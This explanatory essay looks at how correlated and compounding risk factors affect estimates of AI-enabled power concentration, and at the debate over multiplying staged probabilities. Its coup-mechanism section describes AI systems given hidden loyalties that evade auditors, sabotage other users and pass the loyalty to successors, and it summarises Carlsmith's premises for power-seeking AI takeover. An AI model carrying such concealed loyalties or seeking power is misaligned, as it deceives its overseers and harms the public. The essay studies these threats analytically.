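# Correlated and compounding risk factors in estimates of AI power concentration

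## What is being estimated, and the five risk factors

AI power concentration is an outcome in which a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over the important decisions of a country or the world. The group might be the executives of an AI company, a head of state with a few loyal aides, or a handful of military officers. Researchers usually explain this outcome by risk factors, conditions that each make it more likely but are not enough to cause it alone. Five of these recur: a software-only intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff, a large capability lead, secrecy, and automated enforcement. Anyone estimating the overall risk has to decide how the factors are related, because if they tend to occur together, the result may be far from what one gets by treating them as independent.

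### A coup in one country, or control of the world

Definitions of the outcome differ mainly in how much a group must control. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets a very high threshold, requiring that a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today, but it could be a step towards that outcome, or the last step if power were already very concentrated. The profile also excludes cases in which AI systems take power for themselves, though it acknowledges that these can't be cleanly separated from cases in which people take power.

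In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the outcome by three conditions, all of which must hold. AI has to help an actor acquire power, the actor has to use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They use the sociologist Max Weber's notion of power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. A company that grew very rich from AI while courts and elections kept working would have acquired power without disempowering the majority. A junta that took a capital with drones but fell two years later would not meet the entrenchment condition.

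A coup is a narrower event. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers one person or a small group using AI to seize control of a state. It also describes how this could lead to control of the world. Very rapid AI development might give one country dominance over all the others, so a coup in the leading country (the United States now, possibly China later) could give the plotters control of the rest of the world too. But that requires a second event besides the coup, with its own probability.

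These definitions differ widely. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, almost none of them in mature democracies, but nobody came to control the world in that period. Two forecasters who both say 10% (an invented figure) may therefore disagree enormously if one means a coup somewhere and the other means permanent rule over everyone. Power can also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists economic concentration alongside military power grabs, and expects that AI could concentrate power between countries as well as within them.

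The word "lasting" also needs care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that an account of permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction fail. The 80,000 Hours profile argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. A government of AI systems could also go on pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator died, and a ruler of the whole world would face no foreign rival. Hadshar, who also wrote the profile, was more guarded in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She is sceptical of claims about "forever", and thinks such control would be bad enough if it lasted a hundred years, or ten.

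### The five factors

A software-only intelligence explosion would be an acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving its own algorithms and data, with computing hardware held fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Software gets most of the attention because a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. Diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power for experiments might stall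 the loop. If the loop continues, Chan and colleagues see a danger for the distribution of power, because rival governments, competing firms and the separate arms of a state can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far cleverer than the others.

A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far superhuman level within months or about a year, is a separate risk factor from a software loop. A loop could cause a fast takeoff, but it could also fizzle out early, and better hardware could contribute too. Speed is a problem because institutions work at a human pace. New laws, oversight bodies and physical defences may need years of preparation, so Chan and colleagues want governments to start on many of them now, before the capabilities exist. 80,000 Hours adds that elections could lose much of their influence if AI progress is very fast compared with election cycles.

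A capability lead is the gap between the leading AI project and its nearest rival. One can measure it in time (the rival is four months behind) or in capability (the leader's systems can break into networks that the rival's cannot). A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's basic reason for concern is that a lead could undermine the checks different actors would have on each other if they all had the same powerful AI. A leader can also try to prolong a temporary advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging them. Power could become concentrated even without a lead over other companies. Hadshar agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that several closely matched companies could leave power with a small set of executives, or with a committee of officials and developers.

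Secrecy here means that outsiders do not know how capable the best systems are, who is using them, or for what. The motives for it may be good. A company may restrict a model because it could help someone build a weapon, and a government may classify a project to protect it from foreign spies. Disclosure rules do little to inform outsiders. According to Chan and colleagues, mandatory reporting frameworks either cover the internal use of AI in AI research poorly or do not specify what companies must report. Secrecy prevents people from opposing a plan because they do not know about it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar worried that even members of the elite who have some information may struggle to tell ordinary collusion from a deal that would permanently shut them out of power.

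Another risk factor is automated enforcement, meaning policing, surveillance and military force that AI and machines carry out with little human cooperation. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, clerks and police, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Machines could remove that check. They would not have to replace the whole army, because small forces can overthrow a government when the rest of the armed forces stay out of the way. 80,000 Hours lists examples including 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Stead and Hobbs include automated enforcement twice, once as a means of coercing people and once as a cause of entrenchment, because a ruler who no longer needs anyone's labour or service has less reason to bargain with them. It can therefore help a group both to take power and to keep it.

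### Three coup mechanisms, and what each one needs

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. It also calls them risk factors, but they are better kept separate from the five conditions above because each combines several of those conditions.

One mechanism is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. Suppose a military buys robots to replace soldiers amid tension with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority, and he later gives an illegal order. This mechanism requires automated enforcement, or at least the replacement of many officials by AI, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a large lead. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that several equally capable companies could be selling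 systems to the government at the time. In her version, democratic checks have eroded and the companies have failed to coordinate on refusing. The mechanism doesn't require secrecy either, because a popular leader might announce the policy and push it through despite protests and resignations.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests, like a human spy. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI project. The executive would have AI systems do the technical work of hiding a loyalty to him in the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors, and eventually some of these could run military equipment. The method depends on secrecy, and for a coup the compromised systems must also reach the government or the armed forces. A capability lead makes detection harder, since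 auditors may have only weaker AI to examine the leader's systems. Automating AI research also makes detection harder, because it removes human engineers who might notice the loyalty. When Forethought wrote in 2025, researchers had trained models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve as well, so it is unclear whether those hiding loyalties or those looking for them would have the advantage.

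The remaining mechanism, exclusive access, gives a few people sole use of superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking. This can happen when one project pulls ahead of the others, or when executives within a project keep the strongest models to themselves and AI replaces the staff who used to share them. What else the group needs depends on how it uses that skill. It could hack an army's autonomous weapons, if the army already has them. It could use superior political strategy to win elections and dismantle checks on its power, which would require no robots. Or it could secretly build its own force, which today would take many people a long time and would be hard to hide. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this last scenario requires "a really quite big intelligence explosion".

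Forethought does not sort its mechanisms by the five factors. The sorting below follows from its descriptions and from Hadshar's remarks in the interview.

| Factor | Open loyalty to leaders | Secret loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only intelligence explosion | Not needed | Helps, by removing human engineers | Helps; a secret robot army needs an explosion of some kind |
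| Fast takeoff | Helps, through rushed deployment | Helps, by leaving less time for testing | Helps; a secret robot army probably needs it |
| Large capability lead | Not needed | Helps, because auditors have weaker AI | Needed, over rivals or over colleagues and overseers |
| Secrecy | Not needed | Needed | Helps; a secret robot army needs it |
| Automated enforcement | Needed | Needed for a military coup | Needed for hacking an army; the group may build its own; not needed for political routes |

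Only the secret robot army scenario involves all five factors. Someone who multiplies the five probabilities together is therefore estimating something close to that scenario, and leaves out the one in which a president has obedient drones.

The mechanisms also reinforce one another. Openly loyal systems inside a company could plant secret loyalties in their successors. A head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Secretly loyal systems could perform badly for everyone except their master, which would effectively give him exclusive access. Forethought concludes that these interactions make a coup more likely than it would be if the three mechanisms were independent. Its argument is qualitative and does not estimate the size of the effect.

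### Too low or too high?

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a large capability lead and automated enforcement a 20% chance each. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of both, which is correct only if the two are independent. If a leading company would equip the police and the army with its systems, a lead might raise the chance of automated enforcement to 50%, making the chance of both 10%. If a large lead would instead alarm legislators into keeping AI out of the police and the army, it might lower the chance of automated enforcement to 5%, making the chance of both 1%. The chance of both differs by a factor of ten between these two cases, even though the forecaster's starting figures are the same.

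On one view, the product is too low because the factors share causes. The obvious candidate for a shared cause is the automation of AI research. Forethought argues that it could speed up AI progress so much that capabilities in weapons design, hacking and strategy all appear at around the same time. It could also widen the leader's advantage and remove human witnesses from the laboratory. A government that merged its country's AI companies into one classified project would create both a lead and secrecy, and would leave the armed forces with a single supplier. Rivalry between great powers could encourage that merger and also hurry autonomous weapons into service.

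The product may instead be too high, because some of the factors provoke resistance. 80,000 Hours observes that almost everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, and expects them to fight hard to keep what they have. Chan and colleagues suggest that rival states might threaten or take pre-emptive action against a country close to a decisive lead. Even a would-be usurper might hesitate if he suspected that the AI would turn on him once it had helped him seize power.

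How much resistance lowers the estimate depends on the other factors. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the majority might not simply win, mainly because events may move too fast for institutions to respond and people may not understand what is happening. A fast takeoff leaves less time to respond, and secrecy keeps people from seeing why they should. A large lead that everyone can see for three years may well prompt laws that contain it, but the same lead may meet no opposition if it is hidden and only three months old.

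## When multiplying probabilities goes wrong

A forecaster who wants the probability that several risk factors all occur can multiply, provided she multiplies the right numbers. The chain rule of probability specifies them. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The probability that A, B and C all happen is the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both A and B. Each further event multiplies the result by its probability given all the earlier events.

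Suppose a forecaster gives a software-only intelligence explosion a 30% chance, a fast takeoff a 60% chance if the explosion happens, and a large capability lead a 50% chance if both happen. With these invented numbers, the chance of all three is 30% × 60% × 50%, or 9%. She would get a much lower figure by multiplying the marginal probabilities of the three factors. If she thinks a fast takeoff has a 10% chance without an intelligence explosion, its marginal probability is 30% × 60% + 70% × 10%, or 25%. If her marginal probability for a large capability lead is 20%, the product of the three marginals is 30% × 25% × 20%, or 1.5%. That is a sixth of the correct figure, although her beliefs are the same in both calculations.

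Multiplying the factors' individual probabilities gives the correct joint probability when the factors are independent, meaning that each has the same probability whatever happens to the others. Checking the factors two at a time isn't enough to establish this. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first may land heads, the second may land heads, and the two may match. Each of these three events has a 50% chance, and learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of either of the others. But all three happen whenever both coins land heads, which has a 25% chance, while multiplying their individual probabilities gives 12.5%.

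The chain rule also works in any order, including from effect to cause. The forecaster above could start with the probability of a fast takeoff (25%) and multiply it by the probability of an intelligence explosion given a fast takeoff. Her numbers imply 72% for the second probability, and 25% × 72% gives the same 18% for the pair as 30% × 60%. She can therefore use whichever conditional probability she finds easier to judge.

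### How far off the product can be

Marginal probabilities alone leave a wide range of possible joint probabilities. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved the tightest limits that hold without any information about dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues set them out for risk analysts in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004). The probability that n events all occur is at most the probability of the least likely one, and at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative.

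For five factors at 50% each, the product is 3.1%, but the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if the factors always occur together. It can be zero because each factor fails to occur half the time, and those failures can together cover every case. If the factors are at 90% each, each fails to occur only 10% of the time. Even if no two failures overlap, they cover only half of all cases, so the joint probability must be at least 50%, and the product, 59%, can't be badly wrong. Multiplying therefore goes wrong mostly when the factors are individually uncertain or unlikely.

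Ferson and colleagues point out that an analyst who cannot measure a dependence may still be confident of its sign, and knowing the sign narrows the range. If each of the five factors is at least as likely after the earlier ones have occurred as it is on its own, the product of their probabilities is the lower limit. The joint probability then lies between 3.1% and 50%, which is still a sixteenfold range.

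For two events, one more number settles the matter. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a formula that adds a correction to the product:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Here ρ is the correlation coefficient, which is zero under independence. In the earlier example, a large lead and automated enforcement each have an invented probability of 20%, so the square root is 0.16 and a correlation of 0.375 raises the joint probability from 4% to 10%. The same correlation raises the joint probability by a larger factor when the events are rarer. With ρ at 0.2, two events at 50% each occur together 1.2 times as often as independence implies, while two events at 1% each do so about 21 times as often.

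Two events with a 20% probability each cannot have a correlation below −0.25, because the probability of both occurring would then be negative. With five factors, even a full set of pairwise correlations does not determine the probability of every combination. There are 32 possible combinations, and specifying their probabilities takes 31 numbers, since they must sum to 1. The five individual probabilities and ten pairwise correlations supply 15 of these. Modelling methods such as copulas and Bayesian networks fill in the rest by assumption.

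Engineers meet the same problem in fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of parts combine into the failure of a system. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues analyzed the fault tree for a pressure tank with six components, giving each a narrow range of failure probabilities. Assuming the components failed independently, they put the tank's failure probability between about 3 and 4 in 100,000. When they kept the same component ranges but assumed nothing about dependence, the range widened to 2.5 to 19 in 100,000, mostly because the upper end rose almost fivefold.

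### Causal and epistemic dependence

One reason risk factors occur together is that they are causally connected. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, notes that a failure at one stage of a process may directly affect later stages, or an outside influence may affect several stages at once. An intelligence explosion that produces a fast takeoff would be an example of direct influence. A war scare that leads a government both to classify AI research and to buy autonomous weapons would be an example of a common cause. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding and vibration among the common causes that disable several machine components together, and report that such failures can often outweigh random ones.

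Multiplying averages can greatly underestimate a risk when a rare common cause worsens several factors at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee simulated half a million customer-service sessions run by an AI agent, with an attack in about 3% of them. An attack raised the chance of a harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the chance of undoing the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the reach of the damage by 2.5. Multiplying the averages of the three quantities gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration, so the factor of 2.1 can't be applied to political risks. But the simulation shows that a forecaster who considers only typical conditions will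 miss a rare trigger that can dominate the bad outcomes.

The other kind of dependence is epistemic: it comes from the forecaster's uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. Whether AI can automate most of AI research is uncertain in this sense. If the same open question bears on several factors, the forecaster's probabilities for them should move together, even if no factor affects another.

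Suppose a forecaster thinks that an outcome requires four steps, and she has two models of the world. In one, AI is powerful and institutions are weak, and each step has an 80% chance. In the other, each step has a 20% chance. Within either model the steps are independent. She gives each model half of her credence (all of these numbers are invented), so her probability for any single step is 50%. Multiplying four of these gives 6.25%. But the correct calculation finds the chance of all four steps within each model, and then averages:

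(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) / 2 = (40.96% + 0.16%) / 2 = 20.6%

The product of the means is less than a third of the mean of the products. Almost all of the 20.6% comes from the first model.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, her credence in the first model rises from 50% to 80%, and the second step becomes 68% likely. The third is 76% likely after two successes, and the fourth is 79% likely after three. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 20.6%. A forecaster who writes 50% for every step has failed to update on the success of the earlier ones. This is one form of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of multiplying many stages into too low a probability. The size of the correction depends on how far apart the models are. With 60% and 40% in place of 80% and 20%, the answer is 7.8%, not much above the 6.25% that results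 from using 50% for every step.

Nuclear safety analysts call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation. If a plant has two pumps of the same design, analysts usually estimate both failure rates from the same data, so any error in one estimate also appears in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Squaring the average rate of 2% gives a 0.04% chance that both pumps fail, while averaging the squares of the two possible rates gives 0.05%. According to *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017), ignoring the correlation makes the calculated average risk too low.

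Choi also reports that the effect on a plant's total risk has usually been very small, because many different kinds of failure contribute to the total, with correlated ones making up only a modest part, and because data from the individual plant reduce the reliance on shared estimates. Neither reason applies well to AI power concentration. There are five main factors, a few assumptions about what AI will be able to do affect most of them, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate each factor separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as still nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical sectors.

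An estimate may need to allow for both kinds of dependence. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues distinguish dependence between events from dependence between an analyst's uncertain probabilities for those events, and observe that analysts generally assume that these probabilities are independent. In the four-step example, adding causal links inside each model would change the answer again.

The two kinds of correlation also have different practical consequences. If an intelligence explosion causes fast takeoffs, a law that prevents the explosion makes a fast takeoff less likely. If the two events are linked only through the forecaster's uncertainty, preventing one leaves the other as likely as before, though seeing one happen should still raise her estimate of the other.

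### "All" and "any"

The estimates so far concern whether several conditions all hold, but others concern whether at least one does. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two analyses of the danger from AI itself. Joseph Carlsmith models an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to all be true. Nate Soares treats the risk from artificial general intelligence as arising from several conditions, any one of which could bring catastrophe.

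Positive correlation between risk factors raises the chance that all of them occur and lowers the chance that at least one does. As an invented example, suppose five factors each have a 10% chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance that all five occur is 0.001%, and the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they always occur together, both chances are 10%.

If five factors each have a 10% probability, they occur a total of 50 times across 100 possible futures, however they are related. If all five always occur together, ten futures have all of them and 90 have none. If no two ever occur together, 50 futures have exactly one. Positive correlation concentrates the same number of occurrences in fewer futures, so more futures have all five factors and more have none.

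Adding the probabilities gives 50% here, which is correct if no two factors can occur together and too high otherwise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) criticises this kind of addition on the ground that AI risks rarely come from single, independent sources. The sum is still a valid upper limit on the chance that at least one factor occurs, however the factors depend on each other.

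Most real outcomes mix the two structures. EA Forum gives the general form, in which a disaster might occur if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Suppose one route to power concentration requires both a large lead and secrecy, while another requires only automated enforcement, and each factor has an invented probability of 20%. If all three factors are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 23%. If the lead and secrecy always coincide but automated enforcement is independent of them, the chance is 36%. If all three always coincide, it is 20%, which is lower than if they were independent.

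Positive correlation between the factors a route requires makes that route more likely to open, because the factors tend to occur together. But if the routes themselves are positively correlated, they tend to be open at the same time, which lowers the chance that at least one is open for any given probability of each. So whether correlation raises an estimate depends on the routes the forecaster has in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula for a similar reason, since the relevance of each factor depends on the pathway, the deployment and the outcome.

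### Correlation and compounding

Even when all the risk factors are present, they usually don't guarantee power concentration. They compound if their combined effect on its probability is greater than the sum of their separate effects. A large lead and secrecy may compound in this way, since a hidden lead avoids the opposition that a visible one provokes. How often both factors are present is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how correlated they are.

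Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk factors A and B each have a 30% probability, and that the risk of power concentration is zero with neither factor, 5% with exactly one, and 50% with both. If A and B are independent, both occur 9% of the time and exactly one occurs 42% of the time, so the total risk is 9% × 50% + 42% × 5%, or 6.6%. If A and B always occur together, both occur 30% of the time and the total risk is 30% × 50%, or 15%.

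If the risk with both factors is instead 10%, their effects add. The total risk is then 3% whether the factors are independent (9% × 10% + 42% × 5%) or always coincide (30% × 10%), so even the strongest possible correlation makes no difference.

In a third possible case, one factor already causes all the harm, so the other adds nothing. The table shows this case as a 5% risk when both factors are present. It also has a column for factors that never occur together.

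| Risk when both factors occur | Total risk if they never coincide | Total risk if independent | Total risk if they always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (compounding) | 3% | 6.6% | 15% |
| 10% (additive) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% (second factor adds nothing) | 3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

One formula covers the whole table. Write r₁ for the risk with exactly one factor and r₂ for the risk with both, and keep the risk with neither at zero. Then:

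Total risk = r₁ × [P(A) + P(B)] + (r₂ − 2r₁) × P(A and B)

The first term is the total a forecaster gets by adding up the separate effects, which is 3% in every row. The second term corrects that total by multiplying the excess from compounding, r₂ − 2r₁, by the probability that both factors occur. Correlation changes only the joint probability and compounding changes only the excess, so a forecaster needs to know both to calculate the correction. Even strong compounding adds no risk if the factors never occur together. When the excess is negative, as in the bottom row, more correlation lowers the risk.

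A forecaster with good evidence that fast takeoff and a large lead tend to occur together still has to ask how much the second adds to the risk once the first is present. Compared with treating the two as independent, this evidence supports a higher estimate if they compound, and a lower one if either would be enough to concentrate power.

### When factors work against each other

Two factors are negatively dependent when the occurrence of one makes the other less likely. Multiplying their marginal probabilities then overstates the chance that both occur. If you deal four cards from a full pack, for example, each has a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 28,561 chance of four aces. But each ace dealt leaves fewer in the pack, so the true chance is 1 in 270,725, less than a ninth of that estimate.

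Trade-offs and reactions have the same effect outside card games. Ferson and colleagues describe two backup safety systems, one of which always activates first in response to a given kind of alarm. The first wears out while the other stays in good condition, so the two are less likely to fail together than independence implies. If a large lead always prompted legislators to keep AI out of the police and the army, a large lead and automated enforcement would never coincide, and the total risk in the compounding example would fall from 6.6% to 3%.

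Epistemic dependence can also be negative. Suppose a forecaster is torn between two views of AI progress. If algorithms matter most, a software-only intelligence explosion is likely, but rivals copy the ideas quickly and no large lead develops. If computing hardware matters most, an explosion is unlikely, but the owner of the biggest data centres stays far ahead. Suppose also that the forecaster finds the two views equally credible, and that under each view the likely factor has a probability of 80% and the unlikely one 20%. An explosion and a large lead then each have a marginal probability of 50%, and the product is 25%. But the probability of both is only 16%, because it is 80% × 20% under either view.

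When factors have small probabilities, multiplying them can understate their joint probability by more percentage points than it can overstate it. Two factors at 20% each have a product of 4%, but the true figure can be as high as 20% or as low as zero. Because it may be zero, there is no limit to how large the overstatement can be in proportional terms. If any two of the five factors are mutually exclusive, the joint probability of all five is zero, however strongly the other three are correlated.

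Positive and negative links between risk factors can also cancel out. Suppose a large lead, automated enforcement and secrecy each have an invented probability of 20%. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. Now suppose a lead raises the chance of automated enforcement to 50%, because the leading company sells to the police and the army, and those sales make its capabilities hard to hide, so that secrecy has only an 8% chance once the other two are in place. The chain rule gives 20% × 50% × 8%, which is also 0.8%. A forecaster who assumed independence would get the right number but would be wrong about what happens if a law bans the sales.

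## The dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, recounts the case. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "Free-for-all" through the Iowa and New Hampshire contests to an "Endgame" at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put the chance of nomination at about 2%.

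By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance of winning the nomination should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. He won the nomination.

Arbital accepts that a low figure in August may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. It criticizes the 50% that Silver gave each of the last two stages. A candidate who has already won early contests and outlasted most of his rivals is probably stronger than the one Silver had in mind when he wrote the list.

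That mistake accounts for only part of the low estimate. If Silver had used 75% for the last two stages together and kept 50% for each of the first four, he would have reached 4.7%. In a May 2016 article, quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach those figures, he would also have had to give Trump a 60% to 67% chance at each of the first four stages.

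Silver did raise his estimate as the race went on. According to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016), it had reached 12% or 13% by late January, just before voting began. At most two stages were over by then, so his August numbers would have given Trump only 6%. Silver had evidently raised his estimate more in response to Trump's survival than his original stages allowed for.

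Other explanations of the error have little to do with multiplication. Business Insider's *Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports that Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model behind his early forecasts, which he called educated guesses. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and thought that Silver had also neglected polls that clearly favoured Trump. Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, suspected that Silver had chosen the revised figure to be high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

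One nomination is also weak evidence against a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The traders who set the price in March knew the polls and delegate counts, not only that Trump had passed four stages. The Silver case illustrates the alleged fallacy well, but it can't show how common the fallacy is.

### Yudkowsky's charges

In a passage that Arbital quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this style of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and advises against ever using it.

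His main complaint is that people update too little on the earlier stages. Silver certainly knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages. But Arbital suggests that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. A forecaster who thinks Trump will collapse in the autumn can write "suppose he wins New Hampshire" and still picture the weak candidate she started with.

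Staged estimates can also leave out alternative routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a convention fight. Including an unnecessary stage at 50% wrongly halves the estimate.

The remaining charge is that people are reluctant to assign probabilities near 1. Arbital notes that the market price in March implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Those numbers might have sounded reckless to someone who had read about overconfidence, yet long lists of stages require even higher ones. For six stages to multiply to 90%, they must average over 98% each, and 24 stages must average 99.6%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% can't get a total higher than 53% with six stages, or 8% with 24. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding stages, and may do so without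 noticing.

### The case for multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so any error in a staged estimate comes from the choice of stages or their probabilities, and better ones will correct it. Adding stages doesn't change the total if the probabilities are right. For example, a forecaster can split a stage with a 50% chance into two stages at about 71% each. If her total falls whenever she splits a stage, her conditional probabilities are too low.

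In most staged arguments, updating too little probably causes more error than missing routes to the outcome. People who make these arguments usually pick stages that the outcome can hardly do without, so routes that avoid those stages add little to its probability. Updating is harder, partly because a forecaster's numbers rest on general beliefs that aren't listed among the stages. Suppose she thinks institutions usually correct their mistakes, and therefore gives a low chance to each of five institutional failures. When she imagines that the first three have happened, she ought to doubt that general belief, but it's much easier to change only those three items and leave the belief alone.

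The source of the list of stages also matters. Someone who named the stages in advance presumably had a theory that predicted them. If the early stages happen, that theory deserves more trust about the later ones, even if the forecaster can't see why it works.

In estimates of AI power concentration, overlooking alternative routes may be a more important error than failing to condition the probabilities. A head of state with obedient drones needs only some of the five risk factors, so multiplying the probabilities of all five would miss that route even if the forecaster had conditioned each one correctly.

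The name "fallacy" is also risky, because it lets people dismiss a low estimate just because it has many stages, even though some outcomes do require many steps to succeed. Someone who thinks an estimate for the secret robot army is too low should be able to say which stage is unnecessary, or which conditional probability should be higher and why.

Psychologists have also documented the opposite error. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. Many preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which succeeds 52% of the time.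 They overestimated the probability of the conjunction, where every draw must be red, and underestimated that of the disjunction, where one red draw is enough.

In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a related error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the combined scenario more believable.

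These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint. People may overestimate a story's probability when they judge it as a whole, because it is coherent, and underestimate it when they multiply middling probabilities for its parts. A detailed account of an executive who plants secret loyalties and seizes the army invites overestimation, and breaking it into stages is a sensible remedy, provided the forecaster doesn't then set the stage probabilities too low.

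### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the best-known staged estimate of AI risk, concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves permanently disempower humanity. It explicitly leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people, so its numbers are not estimates of AI power concentration and only its method is useful here.

Carlsmith asked how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070. The AI systems he considered would make plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

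| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
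| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned that people using this method may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, that adding premises tends to lower the result, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. For the last reason, he called his estimate a lower bound and said he would raise it by perhaps a percentage point or two. The result ranged from about 1% when he used low values for all the premises to about 40% when he used high ones.

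In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probabilities of individual stages are enough to double a six-stage product. For example, raising the first five figures to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would bring the overall estimate to 10%. No figure rises by more than 11 percentage points, and a reader who looked at any one of these changes might not think it worth disputing.

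Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This isn't independent confirmation, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Rohin Shah, editor of the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter, provided better evidence by assigning his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate. But the two estimates could also be similar because both used the same six premises.

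### Soares's objection and his alternative

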